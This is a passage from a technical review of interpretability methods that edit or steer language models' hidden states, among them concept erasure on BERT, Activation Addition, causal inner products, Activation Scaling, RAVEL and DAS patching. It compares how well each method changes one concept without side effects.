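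Two of the six methods, INLP and RLACE, erase number. RLACE searches for the projection that makes the best linear classifier do as badly as possible. The other four methods are counterfactual. AlterRep is linear, while FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack are non-linear and come from research on fooling image classifiers. These three train a small neural network as a probe and follow its gradient to change the hidden state until the probe predicts the opposite number. A limit ε on the change to each entry of the hidden state sets the strength of the edit.

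The table gives the scores in BERT's last layer, at the strength that gave each method its highest reliability.

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Non-linear, counterfactual | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Non-linear, counterfactual | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Non-linear, counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
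| INLP | Linear, erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

None of the methods scored near 1 on both measures, and beyond a certain strength reliability levelled off or fell.

The non-linear methods' selectivity scores are worse than they look, because an average of 0.4 means that edits meant to reverse the number of "boy" often reversed the number of "keys" as well. Canby and colleagues calculate selectivity as 1 − δ/m, where δ is how far the edit moved the probe's answer for "keys" and m is the furthest it could have moved. If the probe gave a 100% probability that "keys" was plural, and an edit destroyed that information and left the probability at 50%, the score would be 0.5. If the probability started closer to 50%, the same loss would give a higher score. To average 0.4, the edit must therefore have pushed the answer past 50%, towards the opposite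 number, in many sentences.

Correlated training data may have contributed. In the test sentences with a second noun, that noun was plural after about 29% of plural subjects but only 14% of singular ones. Canby and colleagues left such correlations in the data for the probes that guided the edits, because researchers can't always remove them. A probe for the subject's number could therefore partly rely on the other noun, and an edit guided by it would change both. They removed the correlation from the data for the probes that scored the edits.

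### How the ranking changed between layers

AlterRep was the most reliable method only in layers 10 to 12. In layers 1 to 9, all three non-linear methods were more reliable, and PGD and FGSM had the highest scores overall at layer 4. INLP and RLACE were the least reliable in nearly every layer. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number less linearly in its early and middle layers, so evidence for linear representations in the last layer might not apply to them.

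This seems to conflict with Hao and Linzen, whose linear edit reversed the number of BERT's verbs when they applied it to layers 0 to 6. But they edited the subject or the whole sentence, whereas Canby and colleagues edited only the position of the missing verb. In sentences without other cues, Hao and Linzen found that number stayed tied to the subject's position until layer 9. Both findings can be correct if the early information at the verb's position is non-linear and BERT mostly relies on the information at the subject's position.

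### Why erasure scored lowest

AlterRep and INLP used the same classifiers here, but AlterRep's completeness was 1.00 and INLP's was 0.33. Canby and colleagues attribute the gap to erasure itself. A sentence about one boy has a counterpart about several boys, but no English sentence has a subject without number. The scoring probe is therefore applied after erasure to a kind of hidden state that was absent from its training data, and its output may be unreliable.

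An edit can then score low even if it has removed all information about number. About 70% of the subjects in the data were singular. If a probe finds no trace of number and predicts from that frequency alone, it gives singular a probability of 0.7. This is 0.2 from an even split, so completeness is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6 instead of 1. In a leakage test, a new attacker trained on the edited states would do no better than always guessing singular.

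Canby and colleagues argue that a probe trained on unedited states is the right choice for interpreting a model, because the model's own later layers have not been retrained on edited states either. This is reasonable, but it means a completeness score cannot replace a leakage test.

The scores also depend on the type of probe. Canby and colleagues used small neural networks as probes for the table above. When they used linear probes instead, INLP and RLACE appeared more complete and less selective, and AlterRep appeared less selective. The general ranking of the methods stayed the same.

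### Probes and outputs

To relate the scores to behaviour, Canby and colleagues passed the edited last-layer states to BERT's output layer. BERT chose the correct verb form 98.6% of the time before editing, and AlterRep reduced this to nearly zero at most strengths. More reliable edits tended to change accuracy more, but mainly because they were more complete. The non-linear methods had their largest effect at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where completeness was almost perfect but selectivity was much lower. The drop in accuracy therefore confirms that these edits changed the target, but it is weak evidence of whether they changed anything else.

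The selectivity score does not fill this gap either, since an edit could leave the grammatical number of "keys" unchanged and still make BERT replace "locks" with "sings".

Probes can also exaggerate a side effect. The correct verb depends on "boy", not "keys", so BERT may no longer use the number of "keys" at that position. Changing it would lower selectivity without necessarily affecting any prediction.

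The output probabilities at the missing verb's position would answer both questions. The probability ratios of "locks" to "opens" and of "lock" to "open" should stay the same when the subject's number changes, and so should the relative probabilities of adverbs such as "quickly" and "never". An edit could shift the probabilities of all singular verbs relative to all plural ones, as intended, without changing any of these ratios. If it also changed the ratios, the researchers could see which words were affected and by how much, which an average over probe predictions cannot show.

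## Steering the next word and checking the other words

Researchers usually want to keep using a model after steering it, so they have a practical reason to check whether a vector that makes it write about weddings also makes it worse at predicting everything else. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) checks its steering method, Activation Addition, for this problem with two broad tests and a list of individual words.

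### Activation Addition

The method needs only two prompts, such as "weddings" and a blank space. The researcher pads the shorter prompt with spaces to match the longer one, runs the model on each, records the hidden states entering one layer, and subtracts the second set from the first. The researcher then multiplies the difference by a strength *c* and adds it to the hidden states of the first tokens of any new text, and the later layers compute as usual. Turner and colleagues added the wedding vector at layer 16 of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with *c* = 1.

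They scored predictions only at positions they had not edited, so the wedding vector could affect a scored prediction only through attention, which lets later tokens draw on earlier ones. This differs from the four-word example in the first section, where the edit and the predictions were at the same position.

For the first test, they sampled 300,000 web documents, half of which contained at least one of nine words such as "marry", "bride" and "honeymoon". They split the documents into sentences and divided the steered model's perplexity by the original model's. A ratio below 1 means steering improved the predictions. For comparison, they put the word "weddings" in front of each sentence without steering the model.

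| Change | Perplexity ratio, wedding-related sentences | Perplexity ratio, unrelated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Wedding vector | 0.875 | 0.994 |
| "weddings" as a prompt | 0.890 | 1.132 |

The vector improved predictions on related text by about 0.13 nats per token and hardly changed them elsewhere. The prompt gave nearly the same benefit on related text but raised perplexity by 13% on unrelated text. Because the benefits were so similar, the difference in side effects can't come from one intervention being weaker.

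The second test used ConceptNet, a set of 29,774 general-knowledge sentences, each missing its last word. In one, the missing word is what a salad spinner removes (water). Turner and colleagues counted how often the right word was among the model's top *K* guesses, for several values of *K*, and found that the wedding vector made a negligible difference.

### What the averages left out

If one token in every hundred lost 0.3 nats and the rest stayed the same, the perplexity ratio would be only 1.003. Turner and colleagues therefore also measured the change for each token separately, using 500 of the documents and keeping tokens that occurred more than 20 times.

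Most of the largest increases were for wedding words. The probability of "bride" rose about fivefold, and that of "wedding" nearly threefold. But the probabilities of "OG" and "08" also more than doubled. Turner and colleagues conjecture that the model represents these tokens in *superposition* with wedding words, which would make them entangled features. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so some features have to share directions.

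Other tokens became less likely, including "Image" (by 31%), "Apple" (26%) and "Russian" (19%). A larger softmax denominator can't explain drops this large. The wedding words would have to take up about a quarter of the probability in places where "Apple" came next to lower it by 26% on their own. Even where "bride" was the correct next word, the original model typically gave it a probability of only about 0.1%. The drops may be partly chance, though, since these tokens are the extremes of a long list and some may come from only a few documents. Repeating the measurement on new documents would settle this.

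Turner and colleagues noticed that steering made the model worse at predicting sequences of null characters, an invisible filler that occurs in some web text, but they could not explain why. They removed these sequences from the corpus as their only pre-processing step, so the scores do not include this side effect.

Turner and colleagues also ran a random-direction control, but for a different vector, "Anger" minus "Calm". Across dozens of prompts, random vectors of the same length changed the next-token distribution more than the anger vector did, as measured by KL divergence. They take this as evidence that the anger vector is more targeted. However, KL divergence covers all tokens, so it measures how much the distribution changed, not which words changed. They also describe this comparison at strength 1, but their angry completions used strength 10, which made the added vector nearly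 ten times as long as the hidden state it changed.

Random noise of the same length as the strength-1 anger vector left the model's text looking normal, but a vector of similar length made from the gibberish prompt "fdsajl; fs" disrupted the text. A model may be robust to arbitrary noise but still sensitive to any direction that its own layers produce, so a control made from unrelated real prompts would be harder to pass than one made from noise.

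The good result on unrelated text may not extend to other vectors and models. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) reports that Activation Addition does not work consistently across behaviours or prompts, and uses hundreds of contrasting prompt pairs instead of one. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) measured perplexity on questions about many behaviours while steering Llama 3 8B towards each behaviour in turn. At a steering strength of 1, perplexity got worse on almost all topics.

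### When other words should stay the same

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, developed a theory of when a vector can change one concept and nothing else. It applies to causally separable concepts such as gender and capitalisation, for which English has every combination: "king", "queen", "King" and "Queen". *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* describes separability as the basis for an ideal case in which concept directions don't interfere, so steering does no damage.

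The theory concerns the last step of the model, from the hidden state *h* to the logits, where a concept has two directions. One is the difference between output vectors, such as "queen" minus "king", which should point the same way for every such pair. The other is the vector to add to the hidden state. Using the same vector for both can cause side effects.

Suppose the output vectors have two entries, as in the table. "Queen" minus "king" is (2, 0), and the capitalised pair gives the same difference. Capitalising a word adds (1, 1) to its output vector.

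| Word | Output vector | Change in logit after adding (1, 0) to *h* | Change in logit after adding (1, −1) to *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| queen | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| King | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Queen | (3, 1) | 3 | 2 |

Adding (1, 0), which points along the gender difference, makes "queen" more likely relative to "king". It also fails the locality test, because it raises the probability of "King" relative to "king" by a factor of 2.7. Adding (1, −1) has the same effect on gender without changing capitalisation, so a perfectly local edit exists, but it does not point along the difference between the words.

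Ordinary cosine similarity would not have suggested this, because the cosine between the gender difference (2, 0) and the capitalisation difference (1, 1) is 0.71, which makes the two concepts look entangled. The model uses output vectors only in dot products with hidden states. Multiplying every output vector by an invertible matrix A and every hidden state by the inverse of A's transpose therefore leaves all the logits the same, as in the reparameterisation that Xiong describes. The angles between output vectors can change, however, so a cosine between them partly reflects an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

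Park and colleagues replace it with a *causal inner product*, which they define as one that makes the output directions of causally separable concepts orthogonal. Nguyen and Leng restate their concrete example:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(w)⁻¹ v

Cov(w) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, with each token in the vocabulary counted once. For the four words above, it has the rows (1.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 5). With this inverse, the product of (2, 0) and (1, 1) is zero. Multiplying an output direction by the inverse also converts it into a steering direction. For example, (2, 0) becomes (2, −2), which points the same way as the local edit (1, −1).

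The formula works here because gender and capitalisation are uncorrelated across the four words. If the vocabulary had no "Queen", it would give the steering direction (3, 0), which also changes capitalisation, even though (1, −1) would still be local. Correlations between concepts in a real vocabulary can cause the same error.

Some researchers use the inner product as a test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* reports that Park and colleagues found the directions for gender, English to French and country to capital to be mutually orthogonal when the concepts were separable. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) computes the product for each pair of concepts and treats values near zero as a sign of approximate separability. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that this orthogonality occurs "practically everywhere", including where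 it should not. Even random directions are nearly orthogonal in high dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two of them typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. A product near zero is therefore weak evidence that an edit will be local, and researchers still have to make the edit and check the predictions.

### King, queen and capital-K King

Park and colleagues illustrate steering with the prompt "He is the", for which the next word might be "king". If the gender direction is right, adding it should turn "king" into "queen". Nguyen and Leng used 15 prompts from their work for which "king" was the most likely next word, and measured two quantities before and after steering:

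log(P(queen) / P(king)) and log(P(King) / P(king))

A gender vector should raise the first and leave the second unchanged, and a capitalisation vector should do the reverse. A vector from French to Spanish should change neither.

Nguyen and Leng wanted to avoid defining each concept by pairs of single tokens, since a concept such as truthfulness has none. They take differences between hidden states for contrasting prompts, scale each difference to length 1, and treat the scaled differences *x* as random draws from a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the bell curve for directions. Its density is proportional to exp(κ μ·x), where μ is the true concept direction and κ sets how tightly the draws cluster around it. Multiplying the densities of all the draws adds their exponents, so the likelihood depends on μ only through its dot product with the sum of the *x*, and it is highest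 when μ points along that sum. This maximum-likelihood estimate differs from an ordinary difference of means only in giving every pair the same weight.

The experiment added a vector of length 10 at the last layer of LLaMA-2 7B. The gender and capitalisation vectors shifted the predictions as they should, and the French-to-Spanish vector barely shifted them. Directions from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most, failed all three tests. The PCA gender vector made "queen" less likely relative to "king", the PCA capitalisation vector made "King" less likely, and the PCA French-to-Spanish vector made "King" more likely.

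The first two failures may not be much evidence against PCA. A principal component has no inherent sign, so a vector that moves predictions in exactly the wrong direction may only need to be reversed. The language vector is a clearer failure, because reversing it would still change capitalisation, only in the other direction.

A second version of the method measures the length of each difference with the covariance of the output vectors, following Park and colleagues' geometry. It gave nearly the same directions as the plain version, which is expected because the covariance affects only how much each pair counts in the sum. Nguyen and Leng also found that the output vectors of two LLaMA-2 chat models vary by similar amounts along most directions. If the amounts were all equal, the causal inner product would give the same angles as the ordinary one, so ordinary cosines may mislead less in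 these models than in the four-word example. However, Nguyen and Leng's plot omits the most extreme 2% of directions, and a concept could lie along one of those.

The test is hard for capitalisation because "King" and "king" are so similar. But it covers only three tokens, so the gender vector could have made "ruler" or "pope" much more likely without changing either ratio.

### Activation Scaling: from France to Italy

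Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, checked every token at once, and made locality part of the training objective. They wanted to change a model's answer to "Rome is in" from "France" to "Italy" without affecting other tokens. Instead of adding a new vector, they multiply vectors that the model already computes:

h′ = h(1 + βα)

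The model learns a separate number α for each location, such as the output of a given layer at a given token. Setting α to 0.5 makes the vector there 1.5 times as long, and setting α to −2 reverses the vector's direction. The factor β is the same at every location. The edit should favour the right answer at β = 1 and the wrong answer at β = −1.

Training maximises E + λ_F F + λ_M M, where the weights λ_F and λ_M set the importance of the last two terms:

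- *Effectiveness* (E) compares the logits of the two answers. If the wrong answer leads by 2 at β = 1, the score is −2, and likewise if the right answer leads at β = −1. It is zero when both edits succeed. During training, the intended answer also has to lead by a margin *m*.
- *Faithfulness* (F) is minus the KL divergence between the edited and original next-token distributions, summed over β = 1 and β = −1.
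- *Minimality* (M) is minus the sum of the absolute values of all the learned numbers, which pushes most of them towards zero. In the evaluation, Stoehr and colleagues count how many are at least 0.01 in size.

Effectiveness and faithfulness conflict even when an edit has no side effects, because this KL includes the two answer tokens. If "France" has probability 0.6 and "Italy" has 0.3, swapping the two probabilities gives a KL of 0.21 nats even if nothing else changes. The renormalised score from the first section would avoid this.

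Their KL divergence weights each token by its probability after the edit, so it is better at detecting words that an edit introduces than words that it suppresses. With the other tokens rescaled in proportion, raising one unrelated token from 0.1% to 10% gives a divergence of 0.37 nats, while cutting a token from 10% to 0.1% gives only 0.10.

Stoehr and colleagues compared scaling with steering vectors on two tasks, training both methods on the same objective at the same locations. In one task, the prompt contains a false statement that contradicts what the model learned in training, as in "The capital of Germany is Paris. Q: What is the capital of Germany? A:". In the other, the model has to name the person who receives something, as in "When Anne met with Tom, Tom gave the book to". They trained each method on GPT-2 Small with many combinations of λ_F, λ_M and *m*. They then gave each edit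 two scores and looked for the edits that no other edit beat on both.

Of the edits with the best trade-offs between effectiveness and faithfulness, about half were scalings and half were steering vectors. Of those with the best trade-offs between effectiveness and minimality, about 85% were scalings. For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, editing one location per layer and token takes 912 numbers with scaling and 1,459,200 with steering vectors. The steering vectors also lost more of their effectiveness on new prompts. Edits that were highly effective in training tended to have low faithfulness on the test prompts, which suggests overfitting.

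The result depends on the settings, though. The table shows how effective the edits were on the capitals task for one choice of settings. A score of zero is perfect.

| Method | Training prompts | New prompts | New prompts with different wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation scaling | −0.99 | −1.57 | −2.66 |
| Steering vectors | −0.06 | −0.12 | −2.16 |
| Dynamic scaling | −0.11 | −0.30 | −2.10 |

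Here the steering vectors flipped the answer far more reliably than the scalars did. Dynamic scaling, which calculates each α from the hidden state at that location, was almost as reliable as the steering vectors. All three methods did badly when the wording changed, partly because the answer-related words were then at different positions.

When Stoehr and colleagues trained the steering vectors five times on the same prompt, the vectors pointed in different directions each time, although their lengths followed a more consistent pattern. Several directions can evidently produce the same flip, so even an effective and faithful edit does not identify a unique direction for "Italy".

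### RAVEL: changing one attribute of a city

The capitals task has just one pair of answers per prompt. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a harder test of the same kind of knowledge. It tests whether the model still answers that people in Paris speak French after an edit changes the city's continent to Asia.

RAVEL is a benchmark with five types of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each has four to six attributes. For a city, these are its country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. The edit copies part of a hidden state from one entity to another. The model reads "Tokyo is a large city", and the researcher records the hidden state at the last token of "Tokyo". The model then reads "Paris is in the continent of", and the researcher replaces part of the hidden state at "Paris":

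h′ = h_Paris − P h_Paris + P h_Tokyo

P projects onto the directions that supposedly encode the continent. The new component comes from a real city's representation, so the edit is less likely than an arbitrary change to put the model in a state that no text would produce.

*Cause* is the share of prompts about the target attribute whose answer changes to Tokyo's value. *Iso*, short for isolation, is the share of prompts about the other attributes whose answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes. The *Disentangle* score is the mean of the two.

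Huang and colleagues compared seven ways of finding the right part of the hidden state to edit in Llama 2 7B. PCA and a sparse autoencoder learn features without labels, and a classifier then selects the relevant ones. The autoencoder represents each hidden state with a few active features out of 16,384. The third method, RLACE, is an adversarial probe that Canby and colleagues tested as an erasure method, but Huang and colleagues swapped the subspace it found instead of erasing it. Differential binary masking (DBM) selects individual entries of the hidden state, and distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace. Both train directly on the success of the edit. Their multi-task versions, MDBM and MDAS, also train on keeping the other attributes unchanged.

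| Method | Disentangle score, new entities (%) | Disentangle score, new prompt wordings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole hidden state | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DBM | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| MDBM | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

These scores overstate how well the edits work. The unedited model answered about 95% of the prompts correctly, so an edit that did nothing would have an Iso of about 95%, a Cause near zero and a Disentangle score of about 48%. The autoencoder and the adversarial probe scored roughly the same. Under Canby and colleagues' harmonic mean, an edit that did nothing would score near zero.

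The choice of average changes which method is best for verbs. The figures below are for new entities, and the harmonic means are calculated from the published Cause and Iso scores.

| Entity type and method | Cause (%) | Iso (%) | Ordinary mean (%) | Harmonic mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, DAS | 73.0 | 51.3 | 62.1 | 60.3 |
| Cities, MDAS | 57.1 | 89.8 | 73.4 | 69.8 |
| Verbs, DAS | 52.3 | 51.3 | 51.8 | 51.8 |
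| Verbs, MDAS | 8.8 | 90.2 | 49.5 | 16.0 |

For cities, training on the other attributes helped. An edit to the country left the other attributes unchanged 30% of the time with DAS and 83% with MDAS, though the success rate for the country itself fell from 84% to 66%. For verbs, MDAS kept the other attributes fixed mainly by changing almost nothing. It changed the past tense in 1% of cases, compared with 92% for DAS. The model may work out a verb's past tense from the verb's identity instead of storing it separately, in which case no edit at the verb could change one without the other.

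The probe results repeat a point from amnesic probing, that high probe accuracy does not guarantee that an edit will change the model's output. A linear classifier identified the continent of an unseen city from layer 7 with 96% accuracy. When Huang and colleagues swapped the adversarial probe's subspace at layer 16, the continent changed only 21% of the time, compared with 69% for MDAS. The classifier and the edit used different layers, so the 96% and 21% figures are not exactly comparable.

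### Attributes that would not separate

Some pairs of attributes stayed entangled even with MDAS, notably country and language, and latitude and longitude. Language and continent could be separated. The same pairs were difficult for all five supervised methods despite their different training objectives, which suggests that the entanglement comes from the model rather than the methods. But every method edited only the last token of the entity, at a single layer, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may spread an attribute over several tokens or layers.

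The layer made a large difference. From layer 8 onwards, MDAS found a feature that changed the country of unseen cities fairly often, but its Iso was about 0.5 at layer 8 and rose to 0.8 by layer 16. If an edit fails a locality test at one layer, the same concept may still be separable a few layers later.

An entangled pair of attributes is not always evidence of a flaw. A city's country determines its continent, so no city can be in both Japan and Europe. These two attributes are not causally separable, and Park and colleagues' theory does not predict that an edit could separate them. If an edit moves Paris to Japan and the model then gives its continent as "Asia", that answer is consistent with the edit, but RAVEL counts it as a failure of isolation. Time zone names also often begin with the continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai", so an edit that makes the model more likely to write "Asia" will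 change both the continent and the time zone answers.

Knowing a city's latitude tells you little about its longitude. Huang and colleagues list the two among the least correlated attributes, and cities have many combinations of them. Their entanglement is therefore better evidence about how the model represents places than entanglement between correlated attributes would be. It also shows that concepts can vary independently in the world without having separate directions in a model. Latitude and longitude do share an answer format, a number of degrees.

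### Distant and closely related controls

The four studies have quite different standards for what an edit should leave alone.

| Study | Intended change | What should stay the same | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | More wedding words | Sentences without any of nine wedding words; general knowledge | Perplexity; top-*K* accuracy |
| Nguyen and Leng | "king" to "queen" | "King" relative to "king" | Log-ratio of two tokens |
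| Stoehr and colleagues | "France" to "Italy" or back | All other tokens in the same prediction | KL, including the two answers |
| Huang and colleagues | One attribute of an entity | Its other attributes | Whether the answer stays the same |

The wedding vector had the easiest controls. The knowledge that a salad spinner removes water has so little to do with weddings that even a poorly aimed vector might not change it. A vector that represented parties in general, or religious ceremonies, could still pass. Sentences about funerals, christenings and divorces would better test whether the vector represents weddings.

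In Turner and colleagues' list of tokens, "dress" and "dating" became about 80% more likely, though neither is among the nine words that define wedding-related text. Whether these increases count as side effects depends on whether the vector is supposed to represent weddings or anything associated with them. Researchers have to decide this before the test, because otherwise they could count any word that became more likely as related.

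A broad search can find close controls that nobody thought of. In a preliminary experiment, *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* amplified a feature for French in Gemma 2 2B and recorded the change in loss on a random sample of texts. The loss fell most on a French text and rose most on a Dutch one. Tests on English alone would have missed the rise on Dutch. That rise may not be a fault in the edit, because a model steered toward French will give less probability to Dutch words even if nothing else changes. Comparing the relative probabilities of two Dutch words before and after the edit would show whether it had also disturbed the model's ability to predict Dutch.

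Closely related controls are more informative, but there must be a reason to expect the answer to stay the same. Language and continent are a fair pair to test because languages cross continents, whereas a country implies its continent. It also helps to report each control separately. RAVEL's Iso averages over all the other attributes of an entity, so for a city, an edit that always changes the language but never the other four non-target attributes still scores 0.8.

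MDAS and Activation Scaling also have the advantage of training on the locality measure that later evaluates them, which makes their scores harder to interpret. These scores warrant the same caution as an adversary's failure during training. Huang and colleagues test on entities or wordings that were absent from training, but on the same attributes. An edit could be trained to preserve the language and time zone of Paris and still change its population, mayor or river. Testing MDAS on attributes it was not trained to preserve would check for side effects that training missed, just as a newly trained attacker checks for leakage that the original adversary missed.

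## Edits that succeed without finding the concept

An edit can change the intended output, leave unrelated outputs alone, and still work through a mechanism that the unedited model never uses. A locality test can't detect this, because it compares only outputs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen when researchers copy part of a hidden state from one prompt to another, as in the RAVEL edits.

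### A direction made of two parts

To patch along a direction *v* of length 1, the researcher gives the hidden state *h* the same component along *v* as a state *g* from another prompt:

h′ = h + (v·g − v·h)v

The patch changes the output only if *g* and *h* differ along *v* and moving the state along *v* affects the output. If *v* is the direction the model uses for the concept, both conditions hold. But *v* can also be the sum of two unrelated directions, one meeting each condition. The first, which Makelov and colleagues call *disconnected*, varies with the concept, but no later part of the model uses it. The second, which they call *dormant*, hardly varies on normal inputs, but moving the state along it would change the output.

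Their example is a small network that copies its input. It turns a number *x* into the hidden state (x, 0, x), then outputs *x* by adding twice the second entry to the third. The first entry is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. The table shows what happens when the input is 1 and the patch comes from an input of 5, whose hidden state is (5, 0, 5).

| Direction patched | Hidden state afterwards | Output |
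|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third entry, (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First entry, (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second entry, (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second together, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch works because the two inputs differ in the first entry. That difference sets the size of the patch, which adds 2 to both the first and second entries. The second entry is always zero in normal use, so the patch opens a new route to the output. The third entry still holds the old value. Both successful patches give exactly 5, so testing the output cannot distinguish them.

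### The indirect-object case

GPT-2 Small is given an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John visit a store and John then gives milk to someone. It predicts "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier work traced this behavior to attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. Heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 read that signal and copy the other name.

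Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), one of the methods tested on RAVEL, to find a direction for this signal at the last token. They searched the hidden state after layer 8 and the activations inside that layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP). The MLP expands the hidden state to 3,072 numbers, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a matrix that compresses it to 768 numbers, which it adds back to the hidden state. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions are therefore disconnected. The earlier work had found that this MLP contributed little to the task.

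To check each direction, they split it into a disconnected component and a connected remainder and patched along each separately. They also replaced the whole vector. No direction in the hidden state is disconnected from everything downstream, so there they defined the connected part as the 192 dimensions that the three main name-copying heads read. The table shows what percentage of the right name's logit lead each patch removed, and how often the model then predicted the wrong name. If a patch removed more than 100% of the lead, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

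| What the patch replaces | MLP: lead removed (%) | MLP: predictions flipped (%) | Hidden state: lead removed (%) | Hidden state: predictions flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | −8 | 0.0 | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Learned direction | 46.7 | 4.2 | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Connected component only | 13.5 | 0.2 | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Disconnected component only | 0 | 0.0 | 13.9 | 0.4 |

Removing a component that cannot affect anything downstream eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect, and replacing the whole MLP vector slightly increased the right name's lead. The hidden-state direction passed both checks. Its cosine with the direction to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for a typical random direction.

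Overfitting does not explain the MLP result, because Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on new names, places and sentence templates. In another experiment, they trained a direction in an MLP with random weights and added the change that its patch produced to the real MLP's output. This reduced the correct name's lead even more than the original MLP direction had. Random weights contain nothing the model has learned about names. The patch works because the MLP's input already carries the name signal and its output goes to heads that respond to that signal.

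They found the same pattern with facts in GPT-2 XL. A patch along one MLP direction could change the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected component. They also showed that some such patches are nearly equivalent to the edits made by a popular method for changing facts in a model's weights. This would explain an earlier finding that these edits work even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had already argued that a successful edit at a suggested location does not show that the location was necessary or the best choice.

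### A reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these directions as facts about how networks represent information, and argue that the check for a disconnected component can also reject good directions.

Wu and colleagues use the third entry of the copying network as their example, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the true direction. Its connected component is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80% of the effect. The loss occurs because the vector is shorter than 1, which makes the patch too small. Makelov and colleagues rescale components to length 1 before patching. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this example it restores the output to 5.

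The check still fails to separate the true and illusory directions in this network. The network has a single output, so only one direction is connected, and the two rescaled components are identical. Without rescaling, the illusory direction does better than the true one, with an output of 2.6. The check is more informative in GPT-2's MLP, which can have as many as 768 connected dimensions.

Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the small network, where rotating the coordinates makes the illusory direction the one that carries the signal. In GPT-2, a similar change of coordinates would have to mix the MLP's numbers with the hidden state that bypasses it. They also consider whether the MLP might contain two real name signals that cancel out, making the whole block appear inactive, but find this unlikely because their account predicts such a pair in nearly every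 MLP between a component that writes a signal and one that reads it. Their best evidence is the experiment with random weights, since training could not have shaped those weights to cancel anything.

Wu and colleagues also object to measuring success by the reduction in the lead. If a patch lowers the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, it halves the lead without changing the model's behaviour. They interpret the 4.2% of flipped predictions as a failure to find anything. But GPT-2's average lead on this task is about 3.5 logits, or odds of 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of that lead cuts the odds to about 6 to 1, which is a large change even if it seldom flips the answer.

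Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiment with facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so training may only have found a direction that produces the other answer. The indirect-object case is therefore better evidence. When Wu and colleagues reran it, patching the hidden state flipped 70% of predictions and patching the MLP flipped 4%, so the two groups agree on the measurements.

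### Truthfulness edits at random heads

Researchers also use edits to argue that a behaviour is located in a particular part of a model. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this reasoning in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

Wang and Veitch began with an existing method, inference-time intervention, which trains a probe on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones and selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. It then shifts each selected head's output along the difference between its averages for true and false answers. Wang and Veitch scored the model's answers by multiplying truthfulness and informativeness ratings from two fine-tuned language models.

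In an initial random control, editing the probed heads gave much better scores than editing 16 random heads, over 16 random draws (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing the random heads often had no noticeable effect. But this comparison favoured the probed heads. If a head barely distinguishes true answers from false ones, the difference between its averages for the two is mostly noise, so the random heads may simply have received worse edits.

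Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best edit at each set of heads. In each layer, the edit has the form

h′ = h + (a·o) Σ W_k b_k

Here *o* contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and W_k is the matrix that carries head *k*'s output into the hidden state. The vector b_k is the change to head *k*, and a·o sets its strength for each input. To restrict the edit to the chosen heads, they set b_k to zero for all others. They learned *a* and *b* from pairs of a true answer y⁺ and a false answer y⁻ to the same question, using an objective called IPO that normally trains whole models on human preferences. It makes this quantity small:

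(log[P(y⁺)/P₀(y⁺)] − log[P(y⁻)/P₀(y⁻)] − 1/(2τ))²

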